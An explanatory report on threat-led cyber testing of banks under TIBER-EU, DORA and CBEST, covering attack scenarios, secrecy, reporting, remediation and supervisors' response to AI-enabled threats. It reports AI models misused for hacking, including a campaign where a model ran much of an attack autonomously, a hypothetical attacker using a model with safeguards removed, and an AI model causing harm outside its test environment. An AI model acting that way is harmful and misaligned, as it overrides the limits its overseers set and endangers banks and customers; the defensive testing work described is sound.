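Testing suppliers one bank at a time soon becomes impractical. If eight banks depend on the same payment software company and each runs a 12-week attack on it, the company could face 96 weeks of attacks every three-year cycle. EU law allows the banks to run a *pooled test* instead. Their authorities agree on one bank to run it, and that bank's authority normally leads. At least one scenario must target the supplier's own systems. Other authorities can observe or assign their own test manager. A *joint test* works similarly for companies in the same group, or for institutions that share an in-house technology provider.

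In a pooled test, each of the eight banks still needs its own control team and risk assessment, and normally has to go through every step of the procedure. With eight control teams, more people could also give the secret away. The ECB recommends limiting the number of participants and including only institutions that rely on the same systems.

A pooled test works better for a shared supplier than for shared open-source code. Volunteers who maintain a free payment library have no contract with the banks and no staff to join a control team. Testers can exploit a flaw in the library where a bank or supplier uses it, but they can't test the maintainers' ability to respond.

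### How a provider chooses the attacker

Once the scope is settled, the threat-intelligence provider begins its research. To save time, the bank gives it an overview of the systems in scope, the bank's own threat assessment and details of recent attacks.

The provider then profiles the likely attackers' motives, usual methods and probable targets, and scores how severe a threat each attacker poses. It turns the highest-scoring profiles into scenarios, one of which could imitate the criminal group that deceives help desks by phone. The testers advise on which scenarios are feasible before the bank chooses.

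The final set of scenarios must include at least one that disrupts a service, one that corrupts data and one that exposes confidential information. The Commission also requires the proposed scenarios to differ in their attackers and methods. The ECB discourages simply replaying old attacks and encourages testers to combine the methods of several groups.

In the UK, every step of the attack must trace back to a scenario and to a system in scope. The provider describes the steps using an established framework such as MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. It then presents its work at a three-hour workshop, where the regulator comments on it. If the provider finds a serious flaw during its research, it must tell the control group immediately. The bank can fix the flaw, and the testers can later act as if it were still open, so that the test doesn't lose a realistic route.

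A provider in a TIBER-EU country may also start from a sector-wide report, which the ECB calls a *generic threat landscape*. The ECB strongly recommends these reports but doesn't require them. The authority, the industry or both can produce one. It describes the country's main institutions and critical suppliers, their shared weaknesses and the attackers who target them. The national intelligence agency may check it, and the ECB wants it kept up to date as new attackers and methods appear.

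The report gives all providers the same starting point. Otherwise, one provider might decide that AI has made small gangs dangerous while another ignores them, and two similar banks would face very different tests. A country can settle the question once in the report, but a mistake there could affect every test that relies on it.

In the UK, the National Cyber Security Centre mainly provides information. During scoping, the regulator checks whether the bank has joined the centre's free Early Warning Service, which alerts organisations to threats against their networks. Some of the service's data is available nowhere else. The centre also contributes to the regulators' periodic report on lessons from the tests. But an accredited company writes the scenarios, and the Bank of England doesn't list the centre among those responsible for approving them.

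### Where AI changes the attacker

AI could enter an EU test through *scenario-X*, the ECB's name for the one scenario that may imitate an attack nobody has seen yet. If the bank didn't plan one, the control team, testers and test manager can agree to convert an existing scenario during the attack phase, so a model released in week five could still influence the test.

An AI scenario based only on an evaluation score would probably have to be a scenario-X, because a score doesn't identify anyone who is using the model to attack banks. An ordinary threat-led scenario needs evidence about real attackers. Such evidence matters even more in the UK, where the Bank of England asks providers to focus on what is probable rather than theoretically possible, and the CBEST guide has no counterpart to scenario-X.

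The published evidence about real attackers differs on who benefits from AI. The Bank of England (2025), drawing on 13 CBEST tests, lists AI-driven automation, zero-day exploits and custom malware as methods of highly capable attackers, such as state hackers and sophisticated criminals. In the same publication, the National Cyber Security Centre warns that AI has made phishing easier and fraudulent messages harder to recognise. A provider relying on this publication would add AI to the scenarios that already feature the strongest attackers.

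Evidence from the AI developer Anthropic suggests that the scenarios should include weaker attackers too. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account by the user's apparent threat, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from about 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six. More people with low or moderate skill were using the models for live operations as well as preparation.

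Technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score, with a correlation of 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match. The number of techniques didn't predict the score any better. The state-backed spying campaign that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 got the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, fewer than some low-risk users used. It stood out because its operators had connected the model to free hacking tools and let it carry out much of the attack on its own. A provider that ranks attackers by skill or number of techniques could therefore miss some of those who gain most from AI.

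Anthropic could study only the people it caught, and Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. A high score means an account is worrying but doesn't predict a successful attack. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used the model to move through a victim's network, which is a large part of any attack on a payment system. But the data ends before Mythos Preview, so it can't show what less skilled attackers do with models of that class. The data gives banks a stronger reason to include a less skilled attacker in their tests than to trust any particular estimate of how far that attacker would get.

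AI may also make it harder to write scenarios that differ. Attackers who use similar models with the same free tools may end up using similar methods, even if one is a spy and the other an extortionist. A provider could still give each attacker a different goal and budget, but three scenarios might then test much the same defences.

Developers face a related problem when they decide which abilities to test their models for. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, recommends regularly updating the assumptions about attackers to cover new methods and any shift in the balance between attack and defence.

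### One scenario, written twice

Suppose that in 2024 a threat-intelligence provider wrote a ransomware scenario for the bank's instant payments. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money for the key. The provider now rewrites the scenario for a less skilled attacker at the end of 2026. The people, sums and times are invented.

| Line of the scenario | Skilled team, 2024 | Less skilled attacker, late 2026 | Changed? |
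|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Ransom | Ransom | No |
| Target | Instant payments | Instant payments | No |
| Flag | Reach a position from which the payment engine and its backups could be encrypted | The same | No |
| Attacker | Eight criminals, including specialists in break-ins and malware | Two online fraudsters who have never broken into a company | Yes |
| Tools | The group's own malware | An open-weight model with its safeguards removed, connected to free hacking tools | Yes |
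| Budget | $200,000, mostly wages and purchased access | $10,000, mostly computing | Yes |
| Way in | A stolen login bought from another criminal | An exploit that the model writes within a day of a patch for an internet-facing server | Yes |
| Moving through the network | Three weeks of careful work by hand | One night, trying many routes at once | Yes |
| Avoiding detection | Uses the bank's own administrative tools to blend in | Sets off many alarms | Yes |
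| Knowledge of payment systems | Gained in earlier attacks on banks | Whatever the model can explain | Yes |

The lines that describe the attacker change, while those from scoping stay the same. In either version, the testers would stop before encrypting anything. The Bank of England allows testers to go as far as a position from which they could launch a destructive attack, and suggests that banks explore the rest of such scenarios outside the test.

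The evidence for the changed lines varies in strength. It is strongest for the way in, because models have turned many known flaws into working exploits in under an hour. The budget is also plausible, given what evaluators' simulated attacks cost to run. The single night is more speculative, because the simulated networks that models took over within hours had no defenders, and the best results came from models the public could not download. The line on detection follows Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra was hardly better at avoiding detection than its predecessor. If a later evaluation found a large improvement, the provider would need to rewrite that line first. The last line is a guess, because the evaluations provide little evidence about payment systems.

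The 2024 scenario tests whether an analyst can spot a quiet intruder within three weeks. The rewritten one tests whether the bank can patch an exposed server within a day and whether someone will isolate it if alarms go off at two in the morning. A bank might do well at one and badly at the other, so it would learn most by running both.

The rewritten version is also harder to run, because a suitable patch may not come out during the test. If none does, the control team could give the testers the access that an exploit would have gained them, as a leg-up. This would test the night-time response, but not how quickly the bank patches.

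### AI agents on the red team

Expert testers can't easily pretend to be beginners who rely on a model, because they would have to ignore what they know. It would be most realistic to let an AI agent carry out much of the attack in the rewritten scenario, under the testers' control. Researchers have made agents imitate known attacker groups, but on simulated networks. The Bank of England doesn't mention any red team using AI agents in its account of its 13 tests in 2025, and no supervisor appears to have published results from a threat-led test that used them. Testers may already use models for smaller jobs, such as writing code or sorting through what they find.

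The Commission's articles on testers don't mention AI. They require a team of experienced people, so an AI agent could be a tool for that team but couldn't replace it. The ban on touching systems outside the agreed scope would also apply to the agent's actions. An Anthropic model caused harm outside its test environment during an evaluation in July 2026, so a bank would have reason to enforce the scope technically, for example by blocking every address that isn't on the approved list.

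Secrecy is another obstacle. EU rules restrict knowledge of the test to the control team, the bank's board, the testers, the threat-intelligence provider and the authority. If the testers used a model on a developer's servers, the developer could receive and store passwords, maps of the bank's network and evidence that a test was under way. An open-weight model on the testers' own machines would avoid this, and would also be closer to the tools of the less skilled attacker.

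Human supervision would also make an agent less realistic. The usual weekly reports would come too late, because an agent might get from the first server to the payment system overnight. The control team could let it run freely in the office network and require a person to approve each step near the payment engine. This would protect customers but slow the attack where the bank most needs to know how quickly its defenders can react.

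## Who learns the results of a test?

The few people who know about a threat-led test hide it from the bank's defenders until the attack ends, so that the defenders respond as they would to a real intruder. The defenders then learn everything, but the bank and the authority keep the findings from outsiders, because the testers' report explains how to break in. In the earlier example of an EU test, the bank hides the test for ten months, from the authority's letter in January to the end of the attack in November. The rules set no date after which the bank can stop protecting the findings.

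### Hiding the test from the defenders

Defenders who expect an attack are more alert than usual, so the bank would learn little from their response about how they perform in an ordinary week. The European Commission therefore recommends keeping the control team as small as possible, and the team must consult the test managers before telling any defender about the test. In the UK the control group usually needs only one expert for each system in the test.

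Routine work can also reveal a test. The Bank of England asks threat-intelligence providers to avoid, where possible, direct contact with the systems of the bank being tested, because its security team might notice. In CBEST, the provider assesses the bank's own threat-intelligence staff, but only after the attack, because the questions could reveal the test.

The bank also chooses a code name, which everyone uses instead of its real name. Under CBEST, the code name must be unrelated to the organisation's name. Someone who found a page about "Project Heron" on a printer might learn that a bank was being tested, but not which one.

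If the defenders discover the attack, the control team has to keep the alarm from reaching an industry sharing group, which could pass a false warning to other banks. With the test managers' agreement, the control team can tell the analyst who spotted the testers about the test and ask for silence. If the test can continue only as a joint exercise, the European Commission suggests methods such as "catch-and-release", in which the defenders detect the testers and then let them carry on.

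A leak does more damage, because if a manager warns the security team a week before the attack, nobody can tell how the team would have done without the warning. CBEST's control group must immediately report even a suspected leak to the regulator. According to the ECB, the test manager under TIBER-EU can invalidate a test that has lost its secrecy, but should first warn the control team's leader in case the bank can still rescue it. The bank may finish an invalidated test for its own benefit, but it won't receive the attestation that other authorities rely on. A bank testing under DORA would probably have to start again.

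### Who reads which report

After the attack, the defenders need the details to understand what they missed. Officials may need much less. The EU rules define *sensitive information* as information that attackers could readily use against the bank's systems, along with intellectual property, confidential business data and personal data that could cause harm in the wrong hands. The ECB gives machine names and network addresses as examples.

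| Document | DORA tests | TIBER-EU, where DORA does not apply | CBEST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on likely attackers | Control team, testers and test manager; the authority approves it | Control team, testers and test manager | Control group, testers and regulator, including drafts |
| Testers' report | Control team, defenders and test managers | Control team, defenders and test manager | Bank and regulator; the regulator's copy leaves out personal and technical details |
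| Defenders' report | Control team, testers and test managers | Control team, testers and test manager | No direct counterpart; the testers assess the defenders and send the result to the bank and the regulator |
| Summary of findings | The authority running the test, the bank's supervisor and observing authorities abroad | Test manager and observing authorities abroad; the supervisor's role varies by country | No separate document; the testers' report includes summaries for the board and for technical leaders |
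| Remediation plan | The same authorities as for the summary | Test manager and observing authorities abroad; the supervisor may follow it up | Regulator, which comments on the draft |

In the EU, the authority decides how much detail it wants. The test managers can ask for the testers' and defenders' reports with sensitive information removed, and the authority can ask for the same kind of summary. In the UK, the bank removes names, email addresses, system names and configuration details before the regulator sees a report.

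The British regulators' standard contract clauses also require the bank not to redact reports unnecessarily, and entitle the regulators to copies of every draft and final document, with the supporting information, on request. The regulator should therefore learn, for example, that testers moved from the help desk to the payment system through a shared administrator's account, but not the name of the account or the address of the server.

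A bank has even less influence over the CBEST assessment of its defenders. The testers interview the security staff, review the evidence and judge how well the bank detects and responds to attacks. The bank can't vet the result before the regulator receives it. In the EU, by contrast, the defenders write their own report and attach the log entries that show what they detected.

British supervisors belong to the regulator's team for the test, so they see the reports. In the EU, where the Commission encourages authorities to keep supervision separate from work on the tests, a DORA supervisor who isn't involved in the test receives the summary and the remediation plan. The summary includes the routes the testers took, the flags they reached, the vulnerabilities they found and the causes of each successful attack.

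The EU does not strictly separate testing from supervision, though. If different bodies handle the two, the European Commission requires them to share any relevant information. It also wants test managers to help supervisors interpret the summary and the remediation plan. A supervisor who wasn't involved in the test might otherwise take a captured flag as proof of negligence, even if the testers had to be helped three times to reach it.

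Where DORA doesn't apply, each authority that adopts TIBER-EU decides what part supervisors play. The ECB says some authorities may include them throughout, while others may formally exclude them.

A supervisor could also read the most sensitive pages at the bank and take away only notes. The EU test rules don't provide for this and the main CBEST guide doesn't mention it, so both mainly rely on leaving details out of the copies that officials keep. EU supervisors who needed to see more could probably use their general power under DORA to inspect a bank's premises.

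### What authorities abroad receive

If a Dutch bank runs critical payment services in the Netherlands, Belgium and Ireland, the Dutch authority would normally lead the test and tell the Belgian and Irish authorities about it. Those two authorities then have 20 working days to ask to observe or to assign their own test manager.

A test manager assigned by the Belgian authority attends meetings and receives the relevant documents. If the Irish authority only observes, it receives the scope document, the summary, the remediation plan and the attestation, but has no automatic right to the testers' or defenders' reports. The Dutch authority can limit the number of authorities taking part if too many would slow the test down, which also helps keep the test secret.

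An authority that took no part can rely on the *attestation*, in which the lead authority confirms that the test followed the rules. According to the European Commission, it must contain at least:

- the dates of the test and the length of the attack phase in days
- the critical or important functions in scope, and any of them that the testers didn't test
- the other institutions, suppliers and authorities involved
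- whether the bank used its own staff as testers
- the documents that the authority examined.

The attestation certifies that the test was carried out under proper supervision. It doesn't have to mention flags, vulnerabilities or how well the defenders did, and a bank could receive one even if the testers reached every flag. The authority issues it after approving the summary and the remediation plan, which may be long before the bank finishes the repairs.

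*Mutual recognition* means that an authority accepts a test run under another authority's lead instead of ordering its own. It can do this because the lead authority followed every phase and approved the main documents. The ECB hosts a knowledge centre that checks whether each country's version of TIBER-EU is compatible with the common framework. An authority abroad can therefore know that the testers were qualified and attacked for at least 12 weeks without seeing the findings.

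That authority needs more than the attestation to judge how secure the bank is. TIBER-EU allows the bank to also send the summary and the remediation plan, if the parties agree to share the results. An authority can also learn from the attestation that a test doesn't meet its needs. For example, a Portuguese authority worried about the Dutch bank's securities service could see that the test covered only payments.

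The main CBEST guide describes no similar attestation. If a bank wants foreign regulators to accept its CBEST test, it has to involve them from the start, and before the first meeting the regulators must agree on the process and on which documents they will receive. The Bank of England expects the reports to go to all the relevant regulators as required. This takes more coordination than an attestation, but it lets the foreign regulators see what the testers found.

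### Lessons for banks outside the test

Other banks learn from these tests mainly through anonymised summaries. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority base each summary on their analysis of all the tests in a cycle, including the testers' reports and the assessments of each firm's defenders and threat-intelligence staff. The National Cyber Security Centre adds its own advice.

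The Bank of England said in the 2024 edition that it wanted the lessons to benefit the entire UK financial sector. It addressed the summary to heads of security, technology, risk and operations. It encouraged firms to look for similar weaknesses in their own systems, brief their boards and inform their internal auditors. The summary is guidance and doesn't create new regulatory expectations.

The regulators have not always published the whole document. In an undated notice, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said one edition was "being published in full for the first time", but didn't name the year. The 2024 edition appeared on 13 December 2024, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2024). But the Bank of England's *2023 CBEST Thematic* (2023), which presents findings from that year's cycle, is also on the Bank's website. Full publication therefore probably began with the 2023 edition or earlier,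 unless the regulators shortened that edition for the web.

The EU's arrangements are looser. The ECB says each country's testing team should analyse the results of all its tests and share the common findings, threats and vulnerabilities in an appropriate form. The team may also send anonymised findings to the ECB's knowledge centre, which can combine them into a picture of the European financial sector. The Commission's detailed rules don't require an annual publication, so how much a bank learns from tests elsewhere may depend on its country.

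A summary can't be so specific that it identifies the firms tested. The 2025 CBEST edition draws on only 13 tests, and a cycle can include banks, insurers, asset managers and market infrastructures. If only one of the 13 were at a clearing house, a remark about weak controls at clearing houses would identify the firm. The 2024 edition therefore lists general problems, such as administrators who can log in without a second proof of identity. A bank can check for that problem without knowing which firm had it.

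### The case against so much secrecy

Anonymised summaries leave out the details that would most help a bank with the same weakness. Suppose testers reach a payment engine because the bank never changed the default password on the software's built-in maintenance account. Seven other banks use the same software and may have made the same mistake. If the testers discover this in January and the regulators publish their summary in mid-December, the other banks wait eleven months and then receive only general advice to manage passwords properly.

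Coordinated disclosure, the usual way of reporting software flaws, might not help here, because a forgotten password isn't a flaw in the code and there is nothing to patch. If the software were faulty, the bank could tell its maker privately, and a patch would eventually reach all eight banks. With a forgotten password, the supplier could still warn its other customers, but only if it knew about the problem. It would know if its staff had been involved in the test. Otherwise the bank would have to tell it, and the Commission's rules on remediation plans don't require that.

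The testers may know too, since the same firm may work for several banks. But EU rules forbid them to disclose results without permission, so at most they can look for the same mistake at their next client.

The ECB is cautious because detailed technical information about vulnerabilities "may cause great risks in the wrong hands". If the bank warned the seven others about the password while its own account was still open, anyone who saw the warning could use it against the bank. Wider circulation might also make banks less open. The Commission and the ECB want banks to treat a test as a chance to learn, but a bank that expected competitors to read the results would have a reason to choose an easier scope.

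Banks can also share details voluntarily. The 2024 CBEST summary recommends joining CISP, a confidential service run jointly by government and industry, where UK organisations exchange information about cyber threats. A bank could warn others there about the maintenance account without identifying itself publicly. But the main CBEST guide doesn't ask banks to do this after a test, so sharing depends on whether a bank is willing to describe its own weakness.

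Critics can also object that the authorities collect too much. Professional Security quotes a commentator who counted 469 successful attack tactics across 13 CBEST tests, or about 36 per test. Someone who broke into a regulator's files could find in one place what they would otherwise have to work out bank by bank. Critics of Gold Eagle, the American clearing house for flaws, have made a similar objection.

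The authorities protect test results mainly by holding less detail. The British regulators receive reports without technical identifiers, and EU test managers can ask for these to be left out too. The ECB also requires controls on who can see the testers' and defenders' reports, how long people keep them and how they destroy them.

These precautions would slow a thief down, but a report that explains how testers deceived the help desk and then used a shared account could still guide an attacker, even if it names no servers. A code name may also fail to hide the institution's identity. If a report describes the only central securities depository in a small country, most readers in the industry will recognize it.

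Removing details also makes it harder for a regulator to notice that several banks have the same problem. If two banks delete the name of the payment software from their reports, the regulator sees two weak passwords and may not realise that both belong to the same standard maintenance account. An authority that keeps the product's name but removes server names and addresses could make the connection with less risk.

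The ECB's argument about information reaching the wrong hands is strongest before the weakness is fixed. Once the bank has changed the password and checked its logs for intruders, a warning naming the software would harm it much less and could still help the other seven. Neither the Commission's rules nor the main CBEST guide includes a step for releasing more detail at that point.

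## How do test findings get fixed, and does it work?

A threat-led test makes a bank safer only if the bank fixes what the testers found. In the EU, the testers and defenders review the attack together, and the bank then submits a written repair plan. Supervisors follow up on these plans but publish little about how fully banks carry them out.

### Replaying the attack

During the attack, the testers know what they did but not always what the defenders noticed, and the defenders have logs full of events that nobody has connected. In the *replay*, the two sides go through the attack step by step and compare their records.

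Suppose the testers got in by persuading the help desk to reset an employee's password. In the replay, they explain that the reset happened at 10:40 on a Tuesday and that they logged in from abroad nine minutes later. The defenders look up that time and find that their software raised an alert, which an analyst closed as a false alarm. Without the replay, the bank might have bought better alert software when its analysts needed more time to check the alerts they already had.

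The defenders can disagree with the testers. The European Commission requires the defenders' report to include their own analysis of why attacks succeeded and their assessment of the testers' recommendations. For example, the testers might recommend more training for help-desk staff, while the defenders might point out that the help-desk software lets any employee reset an administrator's password.

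The bank must also hold a *purple teaming* exercise, in which the red and blue teams work together. They choose topics from the weaknesses the testers found and anything the testers couldn't test during the attack. They can talk through other attacks, try them on the live systems, or return to a planned attack that the testers never finished. For example, if the testers ran out of time before they reached the backups, they can start there.

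After the covert attack, testers and defenders can work together openly and repeat a step as often as the bank likes. The testers might log in from abroad only once during the attack, but afterwards they can do it ten times in an afternoon while the defenders adjust the alert until it works reliably. Because the defenders know what is coming, though, the exercise doesn't test how they would respond to the same alert if it came unexpectedly at two in the morning.

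In the earlier example, the defenders have only six weeks, over Christmas, to study the testers' report, write their own and take part in the replay. The Commission also wants everyone in the replay to have both reports before it starts, so the defenders have less than six weeks to write theirs.

### The remediation plan

The remediation plan is due eight weeks after the authority confirms that both reports are complete, so in the example it is due 18 weeks after the attack ended. A sensible bank would fix the most dangerous weaknesses long before then.

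The plan must cover every finding from the test. The table shows what the Commission requires for each one and gives an invented example, in which the testers used a shared administrator account to reach the payment system.

| Required content | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Shortcoming | Eleven employees share one administrator account that opens both the office network and the payment system |
| Root cause | The installed version of the payment software allows only one administrator, and nobody has reviewed this exception since 2019 |
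| Measures | Change the password and require a second proof of identity; upgrade the software and give each administrator a separate account |
| Priority | Critical |
| Expected completion | First two measures already complete; upgrade by 30 September 2028 |
| Responsible | Head of payment technology |
| Risk of not acting | An intruder with the password could prepare fraudulent transfers, and the logs would not show who did it |
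| Risk of acting | The upgrade could interrupt payments |

The ECB's *TIBER-EU Remediation Plan Guidance* (2025) lists the same required contents. Under the guidance, the bank should also put one person at management level in charge of the whole plan, rank the findings by how critical they are, and set closing dates accordingly. The Commission sets no maximum time for a repair, so a bank could propose three years for a difficult repair, and the authorities would have to judge whether that was reasonable.

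The ECB wants banks to deal with root causes as well as individual findings. In its example, a bank must patch the machines that the testers found and, if necessary, improve how it patches all its other machines. If the testers got in through five unpatched servers, the bank might find that all five were missing from its inventory. Finding every other missing server could take a year, compared with a day to patch those five.

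The ECB also lets a bank delay fixing a weakness if the risk is within the bank's own limits or the repair would cost far more than it is worth, but the bank has to justify the decision. Delay makes sense for a minor flaw on a training server, but it is harder to defend for a payment system on which other banks depend. If a €3 million repair would prevent €1 million of losses at the bank and €5 million at other banks, a bank that counted only its own losses would leave the weakness in place.

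### Who checks the repairs

Neither the Commission's rules nor the ECB's guidance includes a retest. Purple teaming doesn't replace one, because it takes place before the bank has made most of the repairs. DORA requires banks to have their own methods for confirming that they have fully dealt with the weaknesses their tests reveal. Outside testers may not return until the next threat-led test, normally within three years, and they might then attack a different function by a different route. A bank could check its repairs sooner and cheaply by having someone repeat the original attack route in one of its yearly penetration tests.

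In the UK, firms agree their remediation plans with supervisors. In its 2023 summary of CBEST results, the Bank of England said these plans would remain the main focus for dealing with the tested firms' weaknesses. A year later, the Bank asked those firms to report promptly on repairs still under way.

The Bank of England gives more advice on repairs in the 2025 edition, suggesting that firms plan around reductions in risk, decide early how they will measure whether a finding is closed, and check that each repair works in practice. For the shared account, a firm would need to check that the testers' original steps no longer reach the payment system, because buying new login software would not by itself show that the route is closed. The Bank also wants risk managers and internal auditors to oversee the work, but none of the three summaries describes a retest by the regulators.

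The regulators strongly encourage firms to hire a different testing company each time and will ask for reasons when a firm doesn't. New testers may spot things the previous ones missed. But they won't know the route the previous testers took unless the firm tells them, so they are less likely to retrace it by chance.

The EU test rules set no penalty for a bank that misses the dates in its own plan, so supervisors rely on their general powers. Writing about its supervision as a whole, the ECB (2025) said in November 2025 that it had intensified its follow-up of banks' repairs. It can use legally binding measures against severe weaknesses and says it is ready to take enforcement action when banks leave long-standing deficiencies unrepaired. In its *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026) for euro-area finance ministers, the ECB said that it escalates its measures so that banks act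 on its findings in time, although that passage is mainly about lending and market risks.

A bank that falls behind will probably face questions first, then a binding order, and enforcement only if it still doesn't act. None of these publications describes a bank that paid a penalty for late repairs after a threat-led test, and the Bank of England's summaries don't mention penalties at all. Such a case might well stay confidential, though.

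### Three years of British results

The CBEST summaries are the fullest public record of what testers find. The table compares the main weaknesses listed in the last three editions.

| Area | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access rights | Poorly protected privileged accounts | Overly broad rights; shared administrator accounts | Overly broad rights; too few limits on administrator accounts |
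| Passwords and logins | Passwords in easily accessible internal stores; no second proof of identity for some critical servers | Weak or plain-text passwords; administrators logging in without a second proof of identity | Weak or plain-text passwords, some of them in spreadsheets |
| Patching and configuration | Insecure configuration | Inconsistent configuration; unpatched systems | Inconsistent configuration; unpatched systems |
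| Network separation | Too little separation within company networks | "Flat" networks that are easy to move around in | Too little separation, including between development and live systems |
| Detection and response | Missing logs; too few specialists | Poorly tuned monitoring; failure to contain testers after detecting them | Poorly tuned monitoring; failure to notice data leaving |
| Staff | Technical details exposed in job descriptions and on social media | Staff deceived by phishing and other tricks | The same, and help desks that barely check callers' identity |
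| Stored data | Inadequate protection | Not listed | Weak encryption |

Weaknesses in access rights, passwords, network separation and detection appear in all three editions, from 2023 to 2025. Unpatched systems appear in 2024 and 2025. The regulators called weaknesses in company networks "a recurring issue" in 2023, so the pattern began before that.

In the 2024 findings, some defenders detected the testers but could not shut them out. Others had no separate channel for coordinating their response, so an intruder already in the network could have watched them plan it.

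Of the three editions, only the 2023 one lists good examples. Some firms removed the attackers before they could affect important services, and some had passwords that the testers could not crack. Firms with securely configured basic systems disrupted the simpler attacks that testers made when imitating less skilled attackers. This is encouraging if AI mainly increases the number of less skilled attackers, although the testers were imitating people without AI tools.

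The summaries don't say how many firms had each weakness, so the table can't show whether any weakness is becoming rarer. For example, weak protection of stored data is listed in 2023 and 2025 but not in 2024. This is probably because the regulators tested different firms or emphasised different points, not because firms fixed the problem and then reintroduced it.

The regulators' count of 469 successful attack tactics in the 2025 tests also doesn't show whether defences have changed, because there is no earlier total to compare it with and the regulators don't say how many tactics failed. The defences did badly if the testers tried 500 tactics, but quite well if they tried 5,000.

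Firms' scores for their own threat-intelligence work are another doubtful guide. In 2024, threat-intelligence operations were among the lowest-scoring areas. In 2025, most firms rated operations as their strongest area, and average scores in every area exceeded the firms' targets. Firms may have improved that much in a year, but the scores could also have risen because a different group of firms assessed itself.

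### Figures from the euro area

The ECB draws on experience from "numerous previous tests" in its remediation guidance, but it does not report how many weaknesses testers found or how many the banks fixed. Such counts are also hard to find from the national central banks that run TIBER-EU tests. The nearest substitute is the ECB's yearly review of the banks it supervises, which covers everything from bad loans to management.

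*ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that the 2026 review found deficiencies at 92% of lenders and that nearly three-quarters received poor supervisory scores. The share with poor scores matters more, because supervisors could probably find some deficiency in the technology of almost any large bank. Despite these problems, the ECB kept overall capital requirements broadly stable for 2027 (ECB, 2026).

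The 92% figure is weak evidence of whether threat-led tests work. It comes from a supervisory review, and a bank with poor supplier records, for example, could still catch an intruder quickly. The detailed rules for DORA tests had also been in force for only 16 months when the ECB published the review, so few banks could have finished both a test and the repairs. Some had taken TIBER-EU tests earlier, but Walker's summary doesn't separate those banks from the rest. The figure is more useful as a baseline for later reviews.

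### Do the tests make banks safer?

With 13 tests in a year, even a careful count would be hard to interpret. Suppose nine of 13 firms had weak passwords one year and six of 13 the next. Even if nothing had changed across the sector, a difference at least that large would occur about four times in ten.

The firms also change from year to year, and not all of them are banks. If the regulators returned to each firm every three years, no firm would appear in more than one of the 2023, 2024 and 2025 summaries. A weakness listed in all three would then have turned up in three separate groups of firms, which would not show that any firm had ignored an earlier warning.

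There is no comparison group either. Regulators choose the most important institutions for testing, and these attract more attackers but also spend more on security, so comparing their break-ins with those of untested firms could make testing look more or less effective than it is. Comparing banks already tested with similar banks still waiting would be fairer, but it would work only if the testing order were unrelated to risk, and regulators may well start with the banks that worry them most.

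The authorities that run the tests also write up the results, and they have an interest in showing that the scheme is useful. They have published many unflattering findings about the firms, which counts in their favour, but outsiders can't check their opinion of the scheme itself. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* concludes that it is hard to say whether British or American banks are more secure, partly because individual banks' CBEST results are hidden and partly because US regulators run no equivalent test.

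Supervisors face some outside checks. In February 2026 the European Banking Authority, which coordinates bank regulation in the EU, followed up its 2022 review of how supervisors assess banks' technology risk, according to A&O Shearman's *EBA follow-up report on ICT risk assessment under SREP* (2026). But a review of supervisors' methods doesn't measure whether banks have become harder to break into.

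The British results could mean that the scheme is failing, since testers are still getting in with badly stored passwords after more than ten years of CBEST. American Banker similarly treats the 2025 results as evidence that leading institutions still struggle with the basics despite realistic tests. The Bank of England warns that "tactical fixes alone are insufficient" and often leave the underlying weaknesses in place. That warning deserves weight, because the regulators see the firms' repair plans and have no obvious reason to exaggerate.

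The other reading is that testers find the same kinds of weakness in new places. They need only one way in, and they will usually take the easiest. Suppose 400 of a bank's 40,000 accounts have weak passwords. If the bank cuts that number to 40, testers can still find one of them, and the summary would then list weak passwords in both years.

The lists would look much the same either way, so they are weak evidence that tested firms neglect their repairs. They are better evidence about whether firms learn from other firms' tests. Firms tested in 2025 could have read the 2023 and 2024 summaries, which described most of the same weaknesses, and at least some still had them. General warnings may have helped many other firms, but they did not reach or persuade everyone.

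The authorities' files probably contain better evidence. In the EU, each bank's summary of findings also records the help the testers received and any of their steps the defenders detected. An authority could compare each bank's first and second tests and publish the totals for all banks without naming any. If the testers needed more help the second time and the defenders caught them more often, the repairs would probably be working, even if the testers still found a weak password. The authority would have to allow for harder scenarios and different testers.

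A bank that began its first DORA test in late 2025 would normally begin its second by late 2028, so the EU may have few banks with two tests to compare before 2030. British regulators probably have some already, but their last three summaries don't include this comparison.

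## How are supervisors using evidence about AI models now?

A threat-led test gives a supervisor a detailed picture of one bank every few years. Supervisors had no comparable procedure for evidence about AI models when it arrived in the spring of 2026. Most used existing tools, such as letters, reviews, stress tests and information-sharing groups, mainly to press banks to meet existing requirements faster.

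### Letters and statements

Australia's banking regulator, APRA, wrote to the industry on 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It warned that such models would make attacks more likely, faster and larger. On 15 May the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury issued a joint statement asking British firms to act on governance, vulnerabilities, suppliers, the protection of networks and data, and recovery from attacks.

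On 7 July, Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, wrote to the chief executives of the banks that the ECB supervises directly. Her letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), required each bank to submit an action plan by 31 October. Banks did not have to finish the repairs by then. The order also covered the European units of JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley, according to *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026). Pape also reported that American regulators had still set no formal expectations of their own at the end of May.

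Each plan had to set out measures, resources, responsibilities and dates, much like the remediation plan that follows a threat-led test. A remediation plan responds to testers' findings about the bank's own systems, whereas the ECB was asking banks to respond to a general change in the threat. Buch's short-term priorities were faster patching, better monitoring and a check on suppliers, starting with systems exposed to the internet. Her longer-term priorities included replacing outdated technology. She also told banks to deal promptly with weaknesses that earlier inspections and the ECB's 2024 cyber stress test had exposed.

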